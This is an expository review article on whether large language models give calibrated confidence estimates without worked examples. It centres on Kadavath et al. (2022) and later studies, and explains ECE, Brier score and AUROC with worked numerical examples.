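# Calibrated uncertainty from zero-shot prompting in large language models: Kadavath et al. (2022) and the experiments that tested its claims

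## What it means for a model to know how sure it is

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and it writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Users would therefore like each answer to come with the probability that it is right. The easiest way to get this probability is zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model for it with no worked examples in the prompt and no extra training. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the probabilities obtained this way.

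*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence that models can judge how sure they are. It tested four Anthropic models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger ones generally did better. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the good results were for choosing among listed options. The models' judgments of their own answers were trustworthy only when the prompt included such examples. Much of the later argument depends on this difference between choosing a listed option and judging one's own answer.

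### Three ways to read one answer

Kadavath and colleagues illustrate their prompts with the easy question "Who was the first president of the United States?" Suppose a model answers "George Washington". Where would we look for its confidence in that answer?

One measure of a language model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of "George Washington" is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token lowers the product, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. Confidence is much simpler to measure if the prompt lists lettered options, such as (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The answer is then a single letter, and the model's confidence in George Washington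 is the probability it assigns to "B".

Another way to measure the model's confidence is to use a second prompt that shows the question and the proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability that the model assigns to "True" is called P(True), a name that comes from Kadavath and colleagues.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number ("90%") or a phrase ("high confidence"). Papers usually call this verbalized confidence, though "stated confidence" is plainer. It doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so it is the only one of these methods that works on a system that returns only text. It is also what ordinary users see, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

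Why should the three differ? Token probability attaches to a string of words, and the same claim can take many strings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of the capital of France: a model might answer "Paris", or "It's Paris", or a full sentence, and each wording takes a share of the probability. A model could be all but certain of the city and still put a low probability on any one way of naming it. (One remedy is to sample many answers, group those that mean the same thing and use the share of the largest group as the confidence. If those shares match how often the answers are right, the model has semantic calibration.)

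Questions with several right answers make the problem worse. One of the test questions in Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, is to name any prime number below 208, of which there are 46. A model that spread its probability evenly over these primes would give each one only about 2%, even though any of them would be correct.

P(True) and stated confidence avoid this problem because both concern the claim, however the answer words it. But they have another weakness, since a written "90%" is just more text, and its value depends on what training has taught the model to write in such places. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that a model that imitated human writing perfectly would also express confidence as people do, and most people judge their own accuracy poorly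 on unfamiliar tasks.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. The standard formal definition, in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, is

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a model is calibrated, eighty of every hundred answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is defined for groups of answers, so we can't use it to judge whether 0.8 was the correct confidence for a single answer, such as one about George Washington.

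Discrimination, which is different from calibration, is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers it uses. If a model gives every right answer 31% confidence and every wrong answer 30%, its discrimination is perfect, but the numbers are useless as probabilities.

To measure calibration on a finite set of answers, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

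ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the number of answers in all. Zero is perfect. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

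Suppose a model gives ten answers. It assigns 90% confidence to five of them, and four of those are right. It assigns 60% to the other five, and two of those are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the 90% bin and 0.2 in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared error of the stated confidences. At 90%, a right answer has a squared error of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the 90% answers total 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85. At 60%, a right answer has a squared error of 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36, so the 60% answers total 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40. The sum over all ten answers is 2.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.225.

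To compute AUROC, pair each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which gives 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and lower confidence in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

Now keep the ten answers exactly as they are and change only the confidences.

| Confidence on the two groups of five | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
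|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% and 98% | 0.385 | 0.386 | 0.71 |

Six of the ten answers are right, so a model that says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point with a model that always says 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. An ECE near zero is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a model can tell which of its answers are right. AUROC has the opposite weakness. It doesn't measure whether the confidence levels are accurate, so the overconfident 99% and 98% get the same 0.71 as the well-calibrated 80% and 40%.

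The Brier score responds to both faults. In the example, saying 60% every time scores 0.24. The model in the top row starts from the same 0.24, less 0.04 because its two groups differ in accuracy (0.8 and 0.4, each 0.2 away from the average, and 0.2 squared is 0.04), plus 0.025 for miscalibration, the average of the squared gaps. Its score is 0.225, so the miscalibrated model rightly scores better than the perfectly calibrated constant.

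ECE figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because studies calculate them differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions into each of ten bins, and for multiple-choice questions they count only the option with the highest probability. Other studies use bins of equal width or score every option.

### The readings come apart

One signal from a model can be well calibrated while another is badly calibrated, so how calibrated the model appears depends on which signal is tested. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each. They presented each option in turn as a proposed answer and collected a confidence for it. For one version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the ECE was 0.04 when they read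 P(True) and 0.52 when they asked for a percentage on the same questions.

Exactly one option in four is right, so a constant 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875, the lowest any constant could achieve. Gemma's P(True) values had an ECE of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.180, hardly better than the constant's. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a similar ECE, 0.03, but a Brier score of 0.099. Two models can therefore have nearly equal calibration errors even when one model's confidences are much more informative than the other's.

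The ranking of the three signals also changes with the questions. Lin and colleagues compared them on arithmetic problems using GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They trained the model to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, trained a version of P(True) on the same problems, and left the token probability untrained. They then tested all three on other kinds of problems. On questions with several right answers, such as the one about primes, stated confidence had the lowest calibration error at 16.4 percentage points, followed by token probability at 33.7 and P(True) at 38.4. On multiplication and division the order reversed, with errors of 7.1 for P(True), 9.4 for token probability and 19.0 for stated confidence. Because two of the three signals were trained, these results don't directly show what a model can do when simply asked.

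*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) is the most careful demonstration that the text before an answer affects how well its token probability separates right answers from wrong ones. Most comparisons change the prompt and thereby change the answers too, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. They tested five open chat models on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. When the answers followed the bare question, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. When the same answers followed the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability, the AUROC of token probability rose to 0.76, above that of stated confidence. The average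 token probability rose from 0.15 to 0.73.

The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, whether measured by ECE or AUROC, counting only changes too large to attribute to noise. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. Some contradictions between earlier studies may exist only because the teams measured the same kind of signal after different prompt text.

### Which model, and what is in the prompt

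The first of two further distinctions is between base models and post-trained models. A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of a huge amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for responses that people prefer. Every chat assistant is a post-trained model. Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with base models, which few members of the public use.

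Pretraining rewards a model for putting the right probability on the next token, whereas post-training usually rewards it for giving the right response, which may make its probabilities less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat it as established that post-training damages calibration even where it raises accuracy. They also checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. The lack of published results helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from smaller models that outside researchers can run themselves.

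The other distinction is how much help the model gets from examples. The usual terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked examples. A few-shot prompt contains some examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, and the model's parameters don't change. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on examples, often thousands of them. Brown and colleagues note that other writers had used "zero-shot" for any method that leaves the parameters unchanged, even with examples in the prompt. By that definition, every test of P(True) that Kadavath and colleagues ran would count as zero-shot, which would obscure the difference that worked examples made.

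On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples in the prompt to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. Brown and colleagues concede that the zero-shot setting is sometimes unfairly hard, since even a person may not know what form the answer should take without an example. Poor zero-shot confidence estimates might therefore mean that the model misunderstood the task.

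Examples of graded answers also show the model roughly how often the proposed answers are right. A model that learned only this average and gave it as its confidence in every answer would have an ECE of zero, as the table above shows. Worked examples can therefore improve calibration without improving judgment, so it is worth checking AUROC before concluding that judgment has improved.

### Several claims in one question

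"Can language models say how sure they are?" is thus several questions at once. At least four claims need separate evidence:

- When a base model chooses among listed options, its token probabilities are calibrated without worked examples.
- When a base model judges answers it has produced itself, P(True) is calibrated without worked examples.
- When a base model judges answers it has produced itself, P(True) is calibrated with worked examples in the prompt.
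- When a post-trained model writes out a confidence, the number is calibrated without worked examples.

Each claim about calibration has a counterpart about discrimination, and any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Listed options make it easier for a model to judge how sure to be, because it only has to compare a few candidates, one of which is right. When the model writes its own answer, it may not consider any right ones.

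Brown and colleagues describe scaling up as increasing the size of the model, the size and variety of its data, and the length of its training. Studies of confidence rarely vary all of these in a controlled way, and often use parameter count, or simply accuracy, as a stand-in for scale. For models to come to know how sure they are by scale alone, larger pretraining would have to improve a model's judgment of its own answers, with no worked examples in the prompt and no training in calibration. The confidence signal and the prompt would have to stay the same across model sizes. A lower calibration error would not be enough to show that judgment had improved, since a model that is always very confident lowers its error just by being right more often.

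Comparing chat models from different companies does not isolate the effect of size, because their data and post-training also differ. The four models in Kadavath et al. (2022) come much closer, since they share an architecture and a training procedure and were all trained on 850 billion tokens. Comparing them is a clean test of parameter count, but it does not show the effect of more data.

Few-shot trends do not meet the standard either. Brown and colleagues found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance often grows with model size, which suggests that larger models make better use of examples. If confidence improves with size when the prompt contains examples, the examples may explain part of the improvement.

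Bigger networks are not necessarily better calibrated. Among the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested, larger ones were worse calibrated. A five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. When they varied depth and width separately, expected calibration error (ECE) rose substantially with each. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, and a larger network has more capacity to do so. Language models are trained on different data for a different objective, so the result may not carry over to them, but it does mean that any improvement in calibration with size needs to be shown for each model family.

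Researchers disagree about whether anyone has shown that a model can know how sure it is, and Kapoor and colleagues report "anything but consensus". Some read the evidence as showing that strong models need only be asked. On this view, text is full of talk about correctness and probability, a capable model can learn those concepts from it, and careful prompts then draw out estimates that improve as models do. Kapoor and colleagues place Kadavath et al. here, along with later work by Tian and colleagues on chat models. Others read the evidence as showing that models stay overconfident however one asks. Kapoor and colleagues are closer to this second camp, as are Xiong and colleagues, who found that zero-shot estimates were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones even with GPT-4, then one of the best models available. Researchers also disagree about which signal to trust. *A Survey on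 Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability and others that generally favour token-based methods. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because the two camps ran different experiments. The strongest zero-shot results in Kadavath et al. come from base models that were shown the answer options, while Kapoor and colleagues mainly criticise estimates for answers that a model must compose itself.

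## Choosing among listed answers: the first experiment of Kadavath et al.

To get those zero-shot results, Kadavath and colleagues gave base models multiple-choice questions, read off the probability the models assigned to each option, and checked whether those probabilities were calibrated.

The four models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They were trained on 850 billion tokens, about a tenth of which were computer code. The main test used every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks from many research groups. The team also used MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), QuALITY (understanding of long passages) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

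### From a letter to a confidence

Each prompt followed the layout below, here with a made-up question.

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Choices:
 (A) Venus
 (B) Mercury
 (C) Mars
Answer:
```

The prompt stops after "Answer:", so the model's next token should be one of the letters. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.70, A 0.20 and C 0.10.

The calibration charts count every option, so this question would contribute a right answer at 0.70 and wrong answers at 0.20 and 0.10. The paper's expected calibration error (ECE) counts only the top option, which Kadavath and colleagues say gives a larger error than counting every option would.

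With no worked examples in the prompt, calibration was typically good. It improved when the prompt included five examples and, in almost all cases, as model size increased. The largest models were also well calibrated on the four other sets of questions, including LogiQA, which they found difficult. On TruthfulQA, where larger models can do worse than smaller ones, Kadavath and colleagues saw no such decline when the prompt listed the answer options. The paper plots its calibration errors but does not tabulate them, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size.

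A model can be well calibrated on BIG-Bench as a whole but poorly calibrated on individual tasks. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to every answer on two equally large tasks, and gets 60% right on one and 80% on the other. It is overconfident on the first and underconfident on the second, but perfectly calibrated on the two combined. The paper's appendix shows fairly bad calibration on several large tasks. Someone who cares about one kind of question would have to test calibration on that kind.

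Kadavath and colleagues plotted calibration error against accuracy across BIG-Bench tasks, after rescaling accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and perfection scored 1, and found no noticeable correlation. This suggests that the good calibration was not just a by-product of getting questions right, because models that were highly confident about everything would have had the largest calibration error on the tasks where they were least accurate. The evidence is not decisive, because calibration error is a noisy measure on small tasks. With 100 questions in ten bins, each bin holds ten answers, and a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence was always 50% would still show an average gap of about 0.12 by chance. Noise of that size could hide a real correlation.

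### Why the letters matter

The good results depended on the format. BIG-Bench's default prompt also lists the options, but without letters, and the model has to write out its chosen option in full. Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration with that prompt, so it matters how the model has to give its answer, even when it can see the options.

Having the model answer with the letter of an option avoids splitting probability among different wordings of the same answer. If the model wrote out the option instead, some probability might go to "Washington" and some to "George Washington, the first US president", even when the listed option is "George Washington".

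Lettered options also make the question more like the next-token prediction that pretraining rewards, and Nakkiran and colleagues describe strong evidence that base models are usually calibrated on the next token. In a lettered question, the next token is the whole answer, so calibration over tokens becomes calibration over answers. This is a good reason to expect the result, but also a reason not to expect the same of free-text answers, where the next token is usually only part of the answer.

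Kadavath and colleagues call it crucial that the model is given the options before it chooses. They would not expect calibration without them, because an answer can be worded in many ways. This is an expectation, and the experiment they report compares lettered and unlettered lists of options.

### Ranking the options or knowing the answer

Kadavath and colleagues hoped to infer self-knowledge from calibration. They argue that a model "must know something about what it knows" if it gives calibrated answers to questions like "do you know the answer to X?" But a lettered question asks which listed option is best, not whether the model knows the answer. The researchers acknowledge that to be calibrated on lettered questions, a model only has to weigh a few concrete options against one another.

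Let qᵢ be the probability that option i is right when the model judges it alone, with no list. If exactly one option in the list is right, the correct confidence in option i is

P(i is right | one listed option is right) = qᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼ

If a model judged each of the four options for an obscure question alone, it might give them probabilities of 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. These add up to 0.10, so its confidences over the list should be 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. For an easier question, where the separate judgments are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the confidences over the list are the same. The model has almost no idea of the answer to the first question and a fairly good idea of the answer to the second, but its probabilities for the option letters don't show this difference. Dividing by the total removes that information, which a person would want before trusting an answer the model gave without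 a list.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model can be well calibrated even if it puts 25% on each of four options every time. The larger Anthropic models weren't doing this, since they were more accurate than such a model would be. But Kadavath et al.'s multiple-choice results concern calibration and don't measure how well the letter probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

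### None of the above

To test whether the models could judge options independently, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". The new option was right exactly when the one it replaced had been right. This change makes some questions ambiguous, but it makes sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

To assign the right probability to "none of the above", a model must estimate the total probability of the concrete options, which it can ignore in an ordinary list. In the obscure question above, the first three options have separate probabilities of 6%, 2% and 1%, so "none of the above" should get 91%. In the easier question, it should get 10%. A model that only ranks the concrete options has no basis for telling these cases apart.

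Accuracy on MMLU fell substantially and calibration became much worse, especially for the replaced option itself. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely. If right answers are spread evenly over four positions, "none of the above" is correct for a quarter of the questions, so a model that never chose it could score at most 75%.

Worked examples did not solve the problem. The team drew them at random from the test, so if correct answers were spread evenly across the options, about one example in four would have had "none of the above" as its answer. With five examples, 24% of prompts would include no such case, which might explain some of the failures. With twenty, only 0.3% would, so the prompts almost certainly included the phrase as a correct answer, yet the models did no better and still underused it.

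Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, repeated the test on a broader range of models. They used questions from MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, selected to remove the effect of unstable answers. They replaced the right option in every question with "none of the above", making it the correct answer each time, including in the worked examples. No model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini exceeded 48.5% accuracy in any condition. They hypothesize that models choose whichever option seems least wrong. The two exceptions show that the difficulty isn't universal, and newer models may not share it.

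But a model that can identify every concrete option as wrong could still score low on this test if it gives too little probability to an unusual phrase. Asking about one option at a time avoids that problem.

### True or false

For this version, Kadavath and colleagues took the right option and one randomly chosen wrong option from each question. They put each in a separate prompt as a proposed answer and measured P(True). This doubled the number of questions, and half the proposed answers were true.

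On BIG-Bench, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. Proposed answers it rated almost certainly true were right less often than it predicted, and those it rated almost certainly false were right more often. The MMLU results were similar. Accuracy and calibration both improved as models became more capable, so the larger models didn't achieve low calibration error by assigning 50% to every answer.

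This is better evidence of knowledge than the lettered lists provide, because the prompt has no rival options for the model to compare. It also makes the "none of the above" result harder to interpret. A model that can tell that each option is false has most of what it needs to reject the whole list. The earlier failure was therefore probably due partly to a bias against the phrase, as Kadavath et al. suggest, and not only to ignorance of whether the options were true.

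The test was still easy in some respects. The wrong option was picked at random rather than for being the most tempting, and the proportion of true answers was fixed at one half. People had also written all the proposed answers. A model already assigns a relatively high probability to the wrong answers it produces itself, so those should be harder for it to identify as false. The overconfidence near the extremes also matters, because users would be most inclined to accept or discard answers with extreme probabilities without checking them.

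### Later tests with other models

A strict replication would test base models that differ only in size, using questions with lettered answers and no worked examples. The later studies are broader but less controlled, and many of the models they test are chat models. Kadavath et al. tested their own RLHF models only briefly and found them poorly calibrated, though a simple adjustment largely fixed this.

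Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. They gave the models no worked examples, used two wordings of the prompt, and measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter in the response. Most models were clearly overconfident, and more accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, but with only 14 models the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

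More accurate models, however, tended to have better discrimination. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83, and GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, had an average AUROC of 0.86. The table gives the results for the four families that Plaut and colleagues tested at more than one size.

| Chat model | Parameters | Accuracy | AUROC of letter probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.52 |
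| Falcon | 40 billion | 44.2% | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 40.6% | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 46.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 58.3% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 78.4% | 0.82 |
| Yi | 6 billion | 52.1% | 0.67 |
| Yi | 34 billion | 69.0% | 0.68 |

AUROC rose with size in every family, though barely in Yi. Factors other than size also mattered, since the smaller Llama 3 had about the same accuracy as the largest Llama 2 and a slightly higher AUROC, with roughly a ninth of the parameters. This fits the authors' suggestion that extra parameters help mainly by making a model more capable overall.

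Plaut and colleagues also found that these letter probabilities, though too high, could help decide which answers a model should withhold. They gave models one point for a right answer, zero for declining to answer and minus two for a wrong answer. They used 20 questions with known answers to choose a probability cutoff below which a model would decline. With this cutoff, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions.

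More recent results also show that size and accuracy don't determine calibration. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about patient records. Smaller models generally had larger calibration errors, in line with the original finding. But calibration differed greatly between two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 had 95.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.123, while Llama 3.3 had 95.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.039.

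The first model's error must have been mainly underconfidence. Only 4.3% of its answers were wrong, so if the ECE covers just the chosen options, as is usual, overconfidence can account for at most 0.043 of it. The remaining 0.08 must come from underconfidence in answers that were usually right. Chat models are often overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but they can be underconfident if the test is easy enough.

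Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, come closest to testing the original claim on current base models. They compared base models with their post-trained counterparts on MMLU and three question sets that demand more reasoning, using prompts with three worked examples. Post-training made calibration worse in most families, though not in Mistral's. Many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. Calibration errors were much higher on mathematics and graduate-level science than on MMLU. These results support the view that good letter calibration is easier to find in base models, but one should expect it only on some kinds of question. The study has no controlled series of model sizes, so it cannot confirm the effect of scale.

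It does show how much the result depends on "the right format". Müller and colleagues measured the share of next-token probability that went to the four answer letters. With the prompt they chose for their main results, the average was 99% for instruction-tuned models and only 24% for base models. A plainer prompt raised the base models to 59% but lowered the instruction-tuned ones to 36%. The 27-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 never had a letter among its 20 most likely next tokens, on any of 25,316 questions with any of four prompts, so the team left it out.

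Researchers rescale the letter probabilities so that they add up to 100%. For a base model, the letters may have held only a small share of the probability before rescaling. The rescaled probabilities can therefore be calibrated even if the model would usually have written something other than one of the letters.

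## Judging its own answers: the P(True) experiment of Kadavath et al.

Most questions people ask a language model don't come with a list of options. Kadavath and colleagues had each model answer questions of this kind and then asked the same model whether its answer was true. The larger models had already done well on True/False questions about options written by people, but judging answers they had written themselves posed a new difficulty.

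### How the test works

The procedure starts by sampling an answer at temperature 1. Temperature controls how a model picks tokens. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. Repeated samples therefore differ, and some are wrong.

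The sampled answer then goes into a new prompt, shown here with a made-up question.

```
Question: Which river flows through Vienna?
Proposed Answer: The Danube
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)". Some probability may go to tokens other than the two options, so Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, rescale the two to add up to 1:

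P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If "(A)" has probability 0.60 and "(B)" has 0.20, P(True) is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, one can ask it the same question many times and count how often it answers "(A)" or "(B)", as Tian and colleagues later did with chat models.

This prompt doesn't mark the answer as the model's own. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a language model usually has no explicit way to distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens someone else supplied. The test therefore doesn't require introspection, since the model judges its own answer as it would judge anyone else's claim about the world. Its own answers are harder to judge because its mistakes are ones it already treats as plausible.

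The experiment used five tasks. Three require short answers: TriviaQA, arithmetic, and Lambada, in which the model fills in a word missing from a passage. The other two require long answers. For GSM8k, a set of math word problems, the model judged a complete written solution. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it judged Python code, which counted as correct if it passed the problem's tests.

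A second version of the prompt included five of the model's own samples before the model judged one of them. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The prompt lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington as "brainstormed ideas", and the model has to judge whether James Monroe is right.

This list improved performance significantly on all the short-answer tasks and helped less on the long ones. *VeriHarness* (2026), a study of how models can check their own work on long tasks, suggests one reason such a list could help. Comparing several attempts reveals disagreements that a single attempt would not, and the model can then examine those points.

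A simpler explanation is that the list shows how often each answer came up. Frequent answers are more likely to be right, so a model could do better just by favouring answers that appear more than once. Kadavath and colleagues note a resemblance to self-consistency, a method that samples many answers and keeps the most common one. Two correct programs or written solutions rarely match word for word, which makes counting harder and may be why the long answers benefited less. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model became better at judging a single answer on its merits.

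### Twenty examples from the same task

The best results came from prompts that combined the five samples with 20 worked examples of the True/False judgment. With these prompts, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated and had the lowest Brier score of the three methods compared on every task. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were much more accurate than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size. The paper shows these results in charts without giving the numerical values.

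The examples were a random sample from the test set. Someone with a new kind of question would not have answers already marked right or wrong to use as examples. The examples also show the model roughly how often its answers are right, so it can adjust its overall confidence.

Kadavath and colleagues found that adding examples mainly improved calibration, with less effect on AUROC, which fits this explanation. For instance, moving P(True) from 0.55 to 0.9 for every right answer and from 0.45 to 0.1 for every wrong one would cut the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.01 without changing the AUROC.

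### The results labelled zero-shot

Without the twenty examples, P(True) still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones in the 52-billion-parameter model, but the probabilities typically lay close to 50%. On arithmetic, almost every answer received more than 50%, including the wrong ones. Calibration improved with model size on most tasks but remained poor.

Kadavath and colleagues call these results zero-shot, but the prompt contained six worked examples. They print it in their appendix and say they used it whenever they weren't taking the few-shot approach. It was the first prompt they tried, and they didn't optimise it. Each example consists of a question, a proposed answer and a verdict. The questions are about the third president, the sum of 33 and 4, the name of a civil rights leader, the product of 33 and 849, and the missing words in two sentences.

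This is a few-shot prompt in the usual sense, though its examples don't come from the task being tested. So the paper doesn't test P(True) on a model's own answers with no examples. If calibration was poor with six examples, it was probably no better with none, but the experiment doesn't show this.

Three of the six verdicts are "True" and three are "False". A model that based its estimate on them would put the share of correct answers at one half, which may partly explain why P(True) stayed near 50%. On a task where the model is right one time in ten, that estimate is far too high, and twenty examples from the task would correct it. One could test this explanation by keeping the number of examples fixed and changing the share that are true, but Kadavath and colleagues don't report doing so.

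On GSM8k and HumanEval, however, selecting answers with P(True) above 0.5 seemed to work better with the six fixed examples than with the longer prompt of twenty examples from the task. Kadavath et al. suggest that the length of the answers may be the reason.

### What improves with size

Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. Kadavath and colleagues also conclude that "verification improves faster than generation quality". They base this on the growing margin between the accuracy of answers with P(True) above 0.5 and the accuracy of all answers. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how each measure behaves as accuracy rises.

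Brier scores make small models look too good on tasks they mostly fail. If a model gets a share *a* of its answers right and gives every answer that same confidence, its Brier score is a(1 − a). A model that solves 2% of programming problems can therefore score about 0.02 without telling right answers from wrong ones, while a model that solves half must tell them apart to score below 0.25. On arithmetic, GSM8k and HumanEval, the small models got almost everything wrong, so they could score well by rejecting every answer. Their calibration curves looked good for the same reason. The unimpressive trend in Brier scores on these tasks is therefore not evidence against the larger models.

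The margin has the opposite fault, because it can grow even if judgment doesn't improve. For example, a judge might always accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| All answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 5.5 |
| 10% | 30.8% | 20.8 |
| 20% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| 50% | 80.0% | 30.0 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 |

The judge is equally good in every row, but the margin rises from 5.5 points to 30 as the answers improve, then shrinks when few errors remain. On tasks where the smallest models are almost always wrong, a growing margin could come entirely from better answers.

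The evidence from judging across sizes is much stronger. Kadavath and colleagues had models judge samples from models of other sizes and measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right. Larger models were better judges, but their answers were always harder to judge than those of smaller models. When models judged their own samples, AUROC still rose with size, so the improvement in judging more than made up for the greater difficulty.

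This is good evidence that larger models in this family are better at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. It doesn't show that judging improves faster than answering, because AUROC and accuracy have no common unit. We can't say, for example, whether a rise in AUROC from 0.7 to 0.8 is larger than a rise in accuracy from 30% to 50%.

### Measuring judgment by the answers it selects

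One way to get a common unit is to use the model's judgments to select answers and measure how much accuracy rises. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which appeared a month before Kadavath et al., did this by comparing a model's average sample with the one a judge ranked highest among several.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the idea to base models from seven families, with four worked examples in the prompt. They drew 128 answers to each question, had the model score them, and kept those with good scores. The resulting rise in accuracy is the generation-verification gap. They also computed a relative gap, which divides the rise on each question by the largest rise possible. If accuracy on a question goes from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 25%, because the largest possible rise was 40 points.

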